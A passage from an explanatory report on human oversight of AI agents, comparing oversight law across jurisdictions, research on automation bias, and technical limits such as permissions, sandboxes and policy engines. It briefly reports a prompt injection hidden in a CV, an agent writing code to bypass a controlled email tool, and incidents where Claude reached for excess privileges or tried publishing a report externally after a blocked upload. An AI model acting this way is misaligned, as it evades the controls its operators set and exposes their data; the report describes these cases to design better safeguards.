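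Member states' first draft dropped the proposed change to Article 22, as EDRi reported in March. Their May draft restored it, apparently in a milder form that keeps the article as a right of the individual but still lets firms automate decisions that a human could take. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* that the EU's data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition in principle that the Court of Justice recognised. In the European Parliament, a joint committee draft from June largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, as MLex reported in *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

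None of this is law yet, so the present Article 22 still applies. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that.

### The UK: automate first, but let people challenge the result

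The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*).

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted on the legal blog Inside Privacy. A firm no longer needs an exception to automate most significant decisions, but it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The weekend's rejections could therefore be lawful in the UK if the firm had these safeguards in place.

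The law remains strict for sensitive data, such as information on health, religion or trade union membership. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* generally forbids solely automated decisions based "entirely or partly" on such data, unless the person has explicitly consented or the decision meets narrow conditions. This restriction could easily apply to an agent that reads whole CVs. Out of 400 applicants, a few will probably mention a disability or a union role, and the firm may find it hard to show that these details did not affect the scores.

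#### What counts as meaningful

A decision is solely automated under the new law if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful" and only requires firms to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can clarify the term through regulations, with Parliament's approval, such as by specifying whether approving a batch of rejections counts as meaningful involvement.

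The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Under that test, a decision is not "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence it. The colleague who could have looked in on Saturday might satisfy that test. Since the drafters used different words for everybody else, an unused opportunity is probably not enough for an ordinary employer.

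The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, published on 31 March 2026, proposes a broad meaning for "decision", which the law firm Wiggin summarises as a conclusion or outcome. An agent's low score might therefore count as a decision if it ends somebody's chances, even before the rejection email goes out. The legal publisher Chambers explains that in recruitment a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A recruiter who reads the rejections only after they take effect is too late to meet this requirement, though she can still provide the human intervention that an applicant may request afterwards.

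Practice seems to lag behind the rules. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The sample is too small to estimate reliably how common this is, but the draft impact assessment for the ICO's guidance (ICO, 2026) also mentions inconsistent human involvement.

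The draft guidance covers automated decisions in general. The ICO addressed agents separately in a January 2026 report, *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI*, which sets out early thinking and is not formal guidance. In it, the ICO says that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they use handle personal data.

### Singapore: a framework written for agents

Unlike the rules described so far, which focus on decisions about a person, Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* focuses on agents that can act. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government body responsible for digital industries, published it in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain liable under existing law for what their agents do.

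Under the framework, an organisation should first decide where to use an agent by considering how much error the task can tolerate, how sensitive the data is, whether the agent can reach outside systems, and whether its actions are reversible. An agent that can only read a database needs less supervision than one that can change it. The organisation should then restrict the agent to the tools and data that the task requires. The recruiter's firm, for example, could let its agent draft emails but not send them. The organisation should also have a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline, and should give each agent an identity so that people can trace its actions.

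#### Approval checkpoints

The framework recommends that organisations define checkpoints where a person approves high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. It does not recommend human approval for every step. Unusual behaviour can also trigger a checkpoint, for instance when an agent tries to use a database outside its normal work. Users may set their own thresholds, such as a limit on what an agent can spend.

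Sending the rejections would clearly be a checkpoint. The framework recommends short requests with enough context to decide, so the overseer doesn't have to search raw logs. For the recruiter, that context would have to include the scoring criteria.

#### Training the overseer

The framework treats automation bias as a particular danger with agents, because people come to trust a system that has worked well. It recommends training overseers to recognise common agent failures and regularly auditing whether their oversight still works. The audits are valuable because a firm could otherwise train its recruiters once and never find out that they approve everything.

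Employees who use agents in their daily work also need training. The framework warns that they may lose basic skills when agents take over routine tasks. For example, a recruiter who no longer reads applications may eventually be unable to tell a good shortlist from a bad one.

This addresses the recruiter's problem much more directly than Article 22 or its UK replacement. It covers the whole run, including actions that affect nobody's legal rights. But a firm can ignore it without breaking any law, and it gives a rejected applicant no right to a review.

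### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as hiring, loan screening, healthcare and energy. Companies must also manage risks, protect users, keep documents and, where technically feasible, be able to explain the system's results.

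The duty falls on companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, such as the maker of a hiring agent. The recruiter's firm looks more like a user of the product, so the Korean Act may not require it to assign an overseer, whereas Article 26 of the EU's AI Act would. The Korean Act also gives far less detail than the EU Act's Article 14 about what the overseer must be able to do.

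Enforcement is mild so far. The government can order a company to stop or correct a violation and fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) if it ignores the order. It also announced a grace period of at least a year for fines.

In China, the binding rule closest to the recruiter's case is Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, before today's agents existed. It applies when an automated decision has a major impact on a person's rights and interests. That person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision that the organisation made solely by automated means. Like the GDPR, the law protects the applicant but doesn't specify how anyone should supervise an agent's run. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI mainly concern content, training data and services offered to the public, so they add little for an office agent.

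### The United States: state rules and federal proposals

No US federal law gives job applicants a general right to have a human review an automated rejection. Among the states, California has the most detailed rules on what a human reviewer must do. The California Privacy Protection Agency completed them in 2025 as part of its regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply from 1 January 2027.

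The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business stays outside them only if its human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is more concrete than the UK's "meaningful" standard. Even a senior recruiter would fail it if she approved the shortlist without opening an application.

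Where the rules apply, people get notice and, in principle, a right to opt out. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Employers can also avoid offering it in hiring if they use the technology only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and if it works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An applicant in California may therefore have neither an opt-out nor a human appeal.

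Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 that provided for an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed the law before it took effect and revisited its terms in 2026, so the original text is no longer a reliable guide to its requirements. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring, but this notice rule does not require human involvement.

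#### Federal standards and bills

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. In February 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to promote industry-led standards, with security and agent identity among its first topics. Neither the framework nor the initiative requires anyone to appoint an overseer, though both may shape what companies consider good practice.

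Three major proposals on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, are before Congress or circulating there. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The measures Transformer describes concentrate on developers, and none specifies how a firm should supervise an agent in daily use. The SAFE AI Act comes closest because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That could give developers a reason to build better controls, but the recruiter's firm would still be free to leave the agent unsupervised all weekend.

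### The duties compared

| Rule | What triggers it | Who bears it | What the human must be able to do | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | The controller | Play a meaningful part in the decision or, where an exception applies, review it and change it on request | Yes, since May 2018 |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The controller | Intervene when the person requests it | Yes, since February 2026 |
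| Singapore's framework | Use of an AI agent | Organisations that build or use agents | Approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and recognise common failures | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact AI, including in hiring | Companies that develop AI or offer products based on it | Manage and supervise the system | Yes, since January 2026, with a grace period for fines |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | A solely automated decision with a major impact on a person | The organisation that handles the data | Nothing specific, but the person can refuse the automated decision | Yes, since November 2021 |
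| California's privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision | Businesses that the state's privacy law covers | To stay outside the rules: interpret and analyse the output, and change the decision. On appeal: overturn it | Yes, with compliance due from January 2027 |

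## What a person needs in order to oversee an agent

Most of these rules require the overseer to be able to interpret an output, change a decision, and stop a run. A firm can meet them on paper by giving an employee a title and a login, but that does not ensure she would catch the agent's mistake. Findings from four decades of research on people who supervise machines are mostly discouraging on this point.

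### Four conditions for the overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

- **Causal power:** she can do something that changes the outcome. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does an objection that nobody reads.
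- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would lead to.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on a course of action and follow through. This includes keeping her attention on the task, so a job too dull for a normal person to concentrate on fails the condition.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, and no other interest outweighs that.

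The fourth condition, good intentions, is easy to overlook. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict. Accountability can also backfire, because an overseer who must file a report each time she overrules the system may let a doubtful output pass when she can't explain her doubt. Firms have some influence over intentions, since *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes good ones more likely.

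All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. But their list helps explain what went wrong with the recruiter's agent. The rejections keep going out because no one has both the knowledge and the power needed to stop them. A colleague who looks in on Saturday may know that the firm has dropped the requirement of five years' experience but have no right to stop the run, and the recruiter, who does have that right, is asleep.

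Article 14(4) of the AI Act covers part of this list. Sterz and colleagues match its provisions on overriding and stopping a system to causal power, and its provisions on understanding the system to epistemic access. They find almost nothing on intentions. They also point out that the article requires overseers to be able to interpret a system's output but doesn't mention its input, which matters here because the outdated job advert is an input.

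### Two conditions for the whole arrangement

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask the wider question of when people remain in control of a system that acts without them. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where many states and scholars agreed on the principle without agreeing on what it meant. Having a person present isn't enough, because somebody who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little.

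Their first condition is *tracking*. A system must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. It must also respond to the relevant facts. They illustrate this with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. Somebody then noticed that it was relying on snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

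The recruiter's agent fails this test because its behaviour did not change after the firm changed its mind about experience.

Tracking can also fail across a run even when each step seems sound. Baum and colleagues imagine that the research-group leader's mail agent declines each meeting for a good reason, such as a slot already taken. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are her students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She cares about mentoring and would object if she saw the pattern, but she couldn't see it from any single refusal.

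The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person must meet both requirements. They describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody in this case meets both requirements, so nobody is in control of the weapon, even though everyone has behaved understandably.

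Office software can produce the same gap. The agent's maker may know that it sometimes picks up old documents but assume customers check. The recruiter knows she will have to answer for the shortlist but assumes the agent read the right advert.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system as it acts. A person can control the system by deciding beforehand where and how to use it, if she understands it well enough. The two conditions also do not guarantee a good result, because a system can track the reasons of somebody with bad aims. They are still useful alongside the four conditions for the overseer, which barely address whether the agent was following the firm's wishes.

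Together they give six questions to ask of any point at which a person might intervene:

| Condition | Question | In the recruitment run |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Would a different decision by this person change what happens? | On Monday the recruiter can withdraw a rejection but cannot unsend the email |
| Epistemic access | Does she have the fact that exposes the error, in time to use it? | The firm knows that it dropped the requirement, but nobody sees the agent applying it |
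| Self-control | Can she stay attentive for as long as the task lasts? | Nobody can follow a run from Friday evening to Monday morning |
| Fitting intentions | Does she lose anything by stopping the agent? | She needs a shortlist by Monday |
| Tracking | If the firm's reasons changed, would the agent's behaviour change? | The firm changed its requirements and the agent did not |
| Tracing | Does somebody both understand the agent and expect to answer for it? | The recruiter expects to answer for it, but only the maker knows how it selects documents |

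As a run goes on, a person tends to learn more about what the agent has done but has less power to change the outcome. On Friday the recruiter can still prevent every mistake, but she has no sign of which one is coming. By Monday she can find out exactly what happened, but much of it can no longer be repaired. An intervention point is valuable if it gives a person enough knowledge and enough power at the same time.

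### How attention and skill wear away

Two of the conditions, epistemic access and self-control, depend on human abilities that automation tends to weaken. It does so in several ways that build on one another.

#### Accepting what the machine says

Automation bias can lead a person to miss a problem because the system gave no warning (an error of omission) or to follow the system's bad advice despite evidence against it (an error of commission).

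*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared participants who monitored instruments without help in a simulated flight task with others who also had a highly reliable but imperfect computer aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, participants who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had never had one, although both groups had the same instrument readings. Some participants also followed the aid's wrong recommendations even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted the aid.

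Explanations and training help less than one might hope. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites studies in which explanations made people trust incorrect recommendations more, and one in which this happened even though the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

#### Losing vigilance when faults are rare

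The more reliable a system is, the harder it is for a reviewer to stay attentive. Suppose an agent judges 99 in 100 applications correctly. About four of 390 rejections would then be wrong, and a reviewer may read dozens of sound ones before she finds the first mistake. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to turn to other work when a system rarely fails. If nothing bad happens for a while, this becomes a habit, which psychologists call "learned carelessness".

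The outdated requirement is a different kind of fault. It affects many applicants in the same way, so a small sample would contain several examples. The reviewer would need to know what to look for, but she would not have to stay alert through hundreds of correct decisions.

#### Falling out of the loop

People who do a task themselves know what has happened, what it means and what is likely to come next. Researchers call this situation awareness, and people lose it when they go from doing the work to receiving reports about it. A recruiter whose agent asks for help on Sunday must first work out what it has done since Friday. That may take her an hour, even if she has the authority to decide immediately.

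#### Losing the skill itself

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the longer-term problem in *Ironies of automation* (1983). People automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the same operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The operator now gets less practice but has to handle the hardest cases.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI for some examinations. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. But it measured experienced doctors at their own job, which makes the result more worrying than one from students in a laboratory.

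Bainbridge's irony applies most strongly when the human and the machine make the same judgment. A doctor checking an AI's reading of an image can only compare it with her own. The recruiter doesn't have to be better than the agent at scoring applications, because she can catch its mistake if she knows one fact about her firm that the agent lacks. This is a reason to give overseers questions they have their own information about, and to worry more about overseers who only repeat the machine's work more slowly.

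### What experienced developers do

Much of this research predates AI agents. Dhanorkar and colleagues provide some of the first evidence on how people oversee agents at work. They interviewed 17 people for about an hour each in July and August 2025. These participants should be good at overseeing agents, since all of them used coding agents at least weekly for professional work and 13 had programmed for seven years or more.

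The researchers distinguish four forms of oversight work. The first, *a priori control*, means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another had hardly touched the default settings. In *co-planning*, the developer and agent agree on an approach and split the job into small pieces. One participant had learned to do this after an agent made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one.

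*Real-time monitoring* was rare. Most participants never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked, and relied on cues such as an unusually long run. When they spotted a problem, correcting the agent midway was unreliable, and one participant preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Participants said the most about *post hoc review*, or checking the work afterwards. How closely they checked depended on the stakes. A developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

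Reviewing was hard because the developers hadn't written the code. One spent a long time on a change as small as a font size. And whenever they asked the agent to fix something, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had altered other parts. So they took shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
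- They skimmed outputs and summaries for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One shipped a feature in a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything a fast agent produces. That is fair, but some shortcuts are more reliable than others. A passed test is decent evidence if a person who understands the requirement wrote or checked the test. One participant set the same condition, saying that people could ignore the code only if they took full responsibility for the test cases. Comparing the agent's work with its plan gives much weaker evidence, because the recruiter's agent could follow its plan perfectly and still use the old advert. A second agent's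 agreement, which reassured one developer, would prove little if both agents had read the same document.

The study was small, and 12 participants came from Microsoft, the researchers' own employer. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the neat sequence of four forms partly reflects their questions. They relied on developers' own accounts and did not measure how many errors the developers missed. The participants mostly gave their agents small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch. The interviews can therefore show that skilled people use these shortcuts under good conditions, but not how often the shortcuts fail or what happens in a run that lasts all weekend.

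Agents are probably easier to oversee in software development than in many other fields, because programmers have tests, tools that highlight every change, and earlier versions they can restore. A recruiter has no comparable test to detect when an agent rejects the wrong candidate.

### Does overseeing an agent degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues draw on both the older research and this newer evidence to make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, extended use of AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires, such as critical judgment, situational awareness and knowledge of the field. Current agents make this worse by asking for frequent approvals and producing more text than their users can read.

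Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signals from users, including approvals. A tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, and if developers count her approval as success, later versions may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny even further. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential failure, not one measured in deployed agents.

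#### How much of the evidence comes from agents

The evidence behind the main claim comes from three different settings.

| Setting | Examples that Mitchell and colleagues use | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Older automation | Bainbridge's ironies, experiments on out-of-the-loop performance, boredom among people supervising unmanned vehicles | People who monitor reliable machines lose awareness and find it hard to take over |
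| Chatbots and other AI assistance | The colonoscopy study, reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, users' preference for flattering models | People who hand over thinking may practise it less and trust too easily |
| AI agents | The interviews with 17 developers, an early workshop study of how closely engineers read agents' output, personal accounts on blogs and Reddit | Some overseers skim, get bored and lose touch with the work |

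The evidence is thus thinnest for agents themselves. The literature lacks a study that tests people before and after months of overseeing agents and compares them with colleagues who did not. Delegating a task also differs from overseeing it. The essay writers let a model help with their writing, but nobody had asked them to supervise it. An employee who oversees an agent for two hours a week and otherwise does the work herself might lose little skill. The decline in attention during long monitoring is well established and very likely applies to agents. It is reasonable to infer from other settings that overseeing agents causes lasting damage, but this has not yet been tested.

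Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. The interviews suggest that both views are partly right. The developers did adapt, and splitting work into small tasks, for example, made oversight easier, but other adaptations made it more superficial.

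#### Friction, rotation and practice

The proposed remedies are for developers of agents and the organisations that use them. Developers should add steps that make the overseer think before she approves, such as recording her own view before seeing the agent's or answering a question like "what evidence would change your mind?" Organisations should enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, divide long runs into shifts and have employees regularly do the underlying work without AI. They should also keep the overseer's role separate from that of anyone who benefits from the output.

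*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that add friction to force people to think. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than ordinary AI explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave them out.

A small extra step would have helped the recruiter a lot. If she had been required to score ten applications herself before seeing the agent's results, she would have given a good mark to somebody with four years' experience, seen that the agent gave the same person a poor one, and asked why. Scoring applications herself would also have kept her in practice.

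When overseers rotate, a colleague who takes over on Saturday is rested but doesn't know what happened on Friday, so a shift system needs a proper handover. Even so, Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks and rotation have the advantage of not relying on the overseer to notice that her own judgment has slipped.

### When oversight protects the system instead of the public

Green doubts that such repairs are enough. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require officials to keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" oversight. His first objection is that most evidence shows people can't do what any of these policies require.

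The power to override a system helps only if people use it in the right cases, and they can err by trusting the system too much or by overriding it wrongly. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode the recommendations of risk-assessment software, typically to detain people it had recommended for release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on other defendants with the same score.

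His second objection follows from the first. If oversight doesn't work but everyone assumes it does, a flawed system looks safe enough to use, and the people overseeing it can be blamed for its mistakes. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies that produced the system blamed its operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the detective had not made the decision to buy and use it.

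In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the software. Green finds this reasoning circular, because software that may not change any sentence cannot improve sentencing, which leaves no reason to consult it.

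The same reasoning applies to an agent whose maker advertises that it can process 400 applications over a weekend, but whose terms require customers to check everything it does. A customer who follows the terms loses most of the time the agent was supposed to save her. If she doesn't check everything and something goes wrong, the maker can point to the terms.

In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a crash, than participants who had one. The result concerns their sense of responsibility, not how many crashes they could have prevented. But it suggests that if a firm appoints an overseer in name only, that person may not feel responsible, even if everyone else holds them responsible.

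#### Designing oversight and testing it

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed but warn against dismissing oversight altogether. People sometimes catch a machine's errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Organisations can also change most of the things that make an overseer fail, such as time pressure, conflicting roles, poor interfaces and lack of authority.

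Green's position is closer to this than his criticism suggests. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a result, which resembles approving an agent's action more than setting its limits or reviewing its record. He calls it an open question how far better design could improve that judgment, but he rejects the assumption that it works. He proposes that, before using an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify in writing why it should use one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight is effective. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

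A private firm can carry out the first stage, although it has no electorate to consult. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer finds them, as airports test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. They add that a firm could misuse the results to rate its employees, and that people may learn to look for the planted errors instead of real ones.

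The recruiter's firm could test this on an old hiring round before using the agent on a live one. It could have the agent apply an outdated requirement, give the recruiter the half hour she would normally have, and see whether she notices. If she doesn't, the firm can't rely on her approval to catch such errors, and it can change the task or keep the agent out of hiring. Article 26 of the AI Act doesn't require deployers to provide evidence that their overseers catch errors.

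Such a trial doesn't address Green's objection that some uses of an algorithm may be wrong no matter how accurate it is or how well people check it. He counts police facial recognition among these uses, and better oversight would make such a system harder to oppose.

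## Limits set before the agent starts

Even a recruiter who would overlook an outdated requirement on Monday can decide on Friday that the agent must not send rejections over the weekend. This limit does not depend on her attention during the run, but whether it holds while nobody is watching depends on what enforces it.

### Instructions and barriers

The simplest limit is a sentence in the request, such as "Don't email any applicant until I have approved the list". The model will probably follow it. But as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out, an instruction only makes a violation less likely, because nothing blocks the action if the model requests it anyway. The model may misread the instruction, or the harness may drop it when condensing the record of a long run. Text from someone else may also override it, which is known as prompt injection. For example, an applicant could hide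 a line in his CV that tells the agent to invite him.

If the firm instead withdraws the agent's permission to send email, the mail server refuses the request whatever the model produces. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes compliance as enforced if every action has to pass through a check, and voluntary if the agent calls the check itself and could skip it. Only enforced compliance gives a guarantee. An agent that can write and run code could bypass checks inside its own program. Nannini and colleagues likewise list minimizing an agent's privileges, by means outside the model, as one of the compliance problems specific to agents.

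Instructions are still useful for matters of judgment, such as whether a scoring scheme is fair, because a mail server can't be set up to decide them. Barriers make more sense for anything the firm couldn't accept even once.

### What a firm can limit

Firms usually restrict an agent's tools and data to prevent leaks, but such restrictions would also have prevented the recruiter's mistake. The agent found the old advert because it could search her whole mailbox. It would not have seen that advert if the firm had given it access only to a folder with the current advert and the 400 applications. The mail server and the file store enforce this kind of limit, but somebody has to work out beforehand what the agent needs.

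The agent also needs credentials, the passwords or digital keys that other systems check before granting access. A key can be limited to one folder or set to expire at a certain time, such as when the scoring should be finished. Keys have to match the list of tools. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes an agent that writes its own program to send emails, bypassing the email tool that the firm controls. That program would fail if the agent's key only allowed reading. A person should issue the keys. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and an automated check stopped Claude when it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

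Isolation goes further by putting the agent in a closed computing environment, or sandbox. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), agents are much easier to oversee when their operators limit how they can directly affect the world, for example by preventing them from posting online or editing a computer's files. The recruiter's agent could score applications on a copy of the database with no connection to the mail server. The operating system and the network enforce the separation. Isolation suits the scoring but not the last step, because an isolated agent can't invite anybody to an interview.

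Budgets cap the money, time or number of steps that a run can use. The harness or an outside service keeps count. A budget doesn't prevent wrong rejections, but it limits the damage. With a cap of 20 emails a day, the agent could have sent at most 60 wrong letters between Friday and Sunday, even though nobody had noticed the old advert. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* includes an example rule that restricts an agent to permitted hours, which software can check once, when the task starts. A run that begins at ten to six on Friday would pass that check and then continue all weekend, unless the software also checks the time before each action.

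A firm can also forbid certain actions outright. Anthropic designed Claude Code's automated check never to approve some categories of action, such as sending secret data outside the organisation, and customers can add their own. The check runs outside the agent's model, but it is also a model, one that classifies actions as safe or risky, so it can miss something. A rule that blocks one named command is exact but doesn't cover other commands with the same effect, and agents look for another way when one fails. In another incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Forbidding an outcome, such as any transfer outside the firm, is therefore safer than forbidding only one way to reach it.

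Finally, the firm can set conditions under which the agent must ask a person. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of loop specifications, which are written plans for how a coding agent should keep working without step-by-step prompts. Human approval appeared in 36% of them, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial or external, or that affected live systems. Software can enforce such conditions because it can detect, for example, that an email is going to an outside address. An instruction such as "Ask if you are unsure" relies instead on the model to recognise its own uncertainty. The recruiter's agent would have had no reason to ask, because its advert looked valid.

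### When two permitted steps make a forbidden sequence

Most of these limits apply to one action at a time. Suppose the recruiter's agent may read her mailbox and email people outside the firm, since the job requires both. While searching for the advert, it opens a colleague's sick note. It then emails ten candidates and tells one of them that interviews will be late because the colleague is in hospital. The firm permitted each step, but together they disclose medical information.

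Ordinary access control can't prevent this without removing one of the two permissions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* proposes rules that evaluate each proposed action using the path, meaning everything the agent has done so far in the run. A rule takes four inputs: the agent's registered details, the path, the proposed action, and a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. It returns the probability that the action would violate the rule. Access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action.

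To protect the sick note, the firm could label data by sensitivity on a scale up to 5. Whenever the agent tries to send something outside, the paper's rule against leaks calculates a score by dividing the highest level the agent has touched by the top of the scale. If applications count as 2 and medical notes as 5, an email to a candidate scores 0.4 before the agent opens the note and 1 afterwards. The rule is blunt, because every later outgoing email also scores 1, even if it doesn't mention anyone's health. The shared record applies the same rule to sub-agents, so one can't read the note and leave another to send the email.

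Software outside the agent, which the paper calls a policy engine, combines the rules' scores p₁, p₂ and so on into one:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Depending on the result, the engine allows the action, pauses it so a person can decide or the agent can receive a hint, or blocks it and ends the task. The formula treats the rules as independent, and small scores add up quickly. Ten rules that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65, so the engine might block an action that no single rule would have stopped. The paper recommends first running new rules without enforcing them to see what they would have blocked.

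Path rules could also have caught the recruiter's mistake. The firm could block all scoring until the agent has opened the current advert in the personnel system. But somebody has to think of that rule and word it carefully. One of the paper's examples blocks external actions by a high-risk agent unless the path contains a human approval. Taken literally, that rule would let a single approval for the ten invitations also release the 390 rejections.

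The proposal is conceptual and has not been tested in experiments. Two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, a company that develops such an engine. The scores in Kyvvu's engine are only rough measures of severity, because nobody has enough data yet to turn them into probabilities. The design assumes that agents don't plan their way around the rules. The authors considered this assumption reasonable for the agents of early 2026, but fragile.

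### Writing the reasons down

Baum and colleagues argue more broadly for working in advance. They build on engineer Thomas Sheridan's division of supervision into planning a task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning for next time. Because close monitoring would cancel the benefit of delegating, they place most emphasis on the steps before and after the run.

Managers have always delegated this way, but they could rely on employees to understand the firm's priorities. Employees learn these through training and conversation, and a manager can ask whether they see why something matters. An agent has no such background, so its user has to state the priorities explicitly. Baum and colleagues' mail agent might forward an unpublished manuscript six times, each time for a decent reason, and spread confidential work further than the research-group leader would have allowed.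 To judge any one of those emails, the agent would need to know how much the leader cares about confidentiality overall.

They call the written result a normative agenda. It sets out the purposes of the job, what the agent may and may not do, the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. They don't expect the agenda to be complete. Its author reviews what the agent did, finds what she left out and revises it. The first agenda for the hiring run might not mention job adverts, an omission she would correct in the second. The correction would help later applicants more than the 390 people in the first run.

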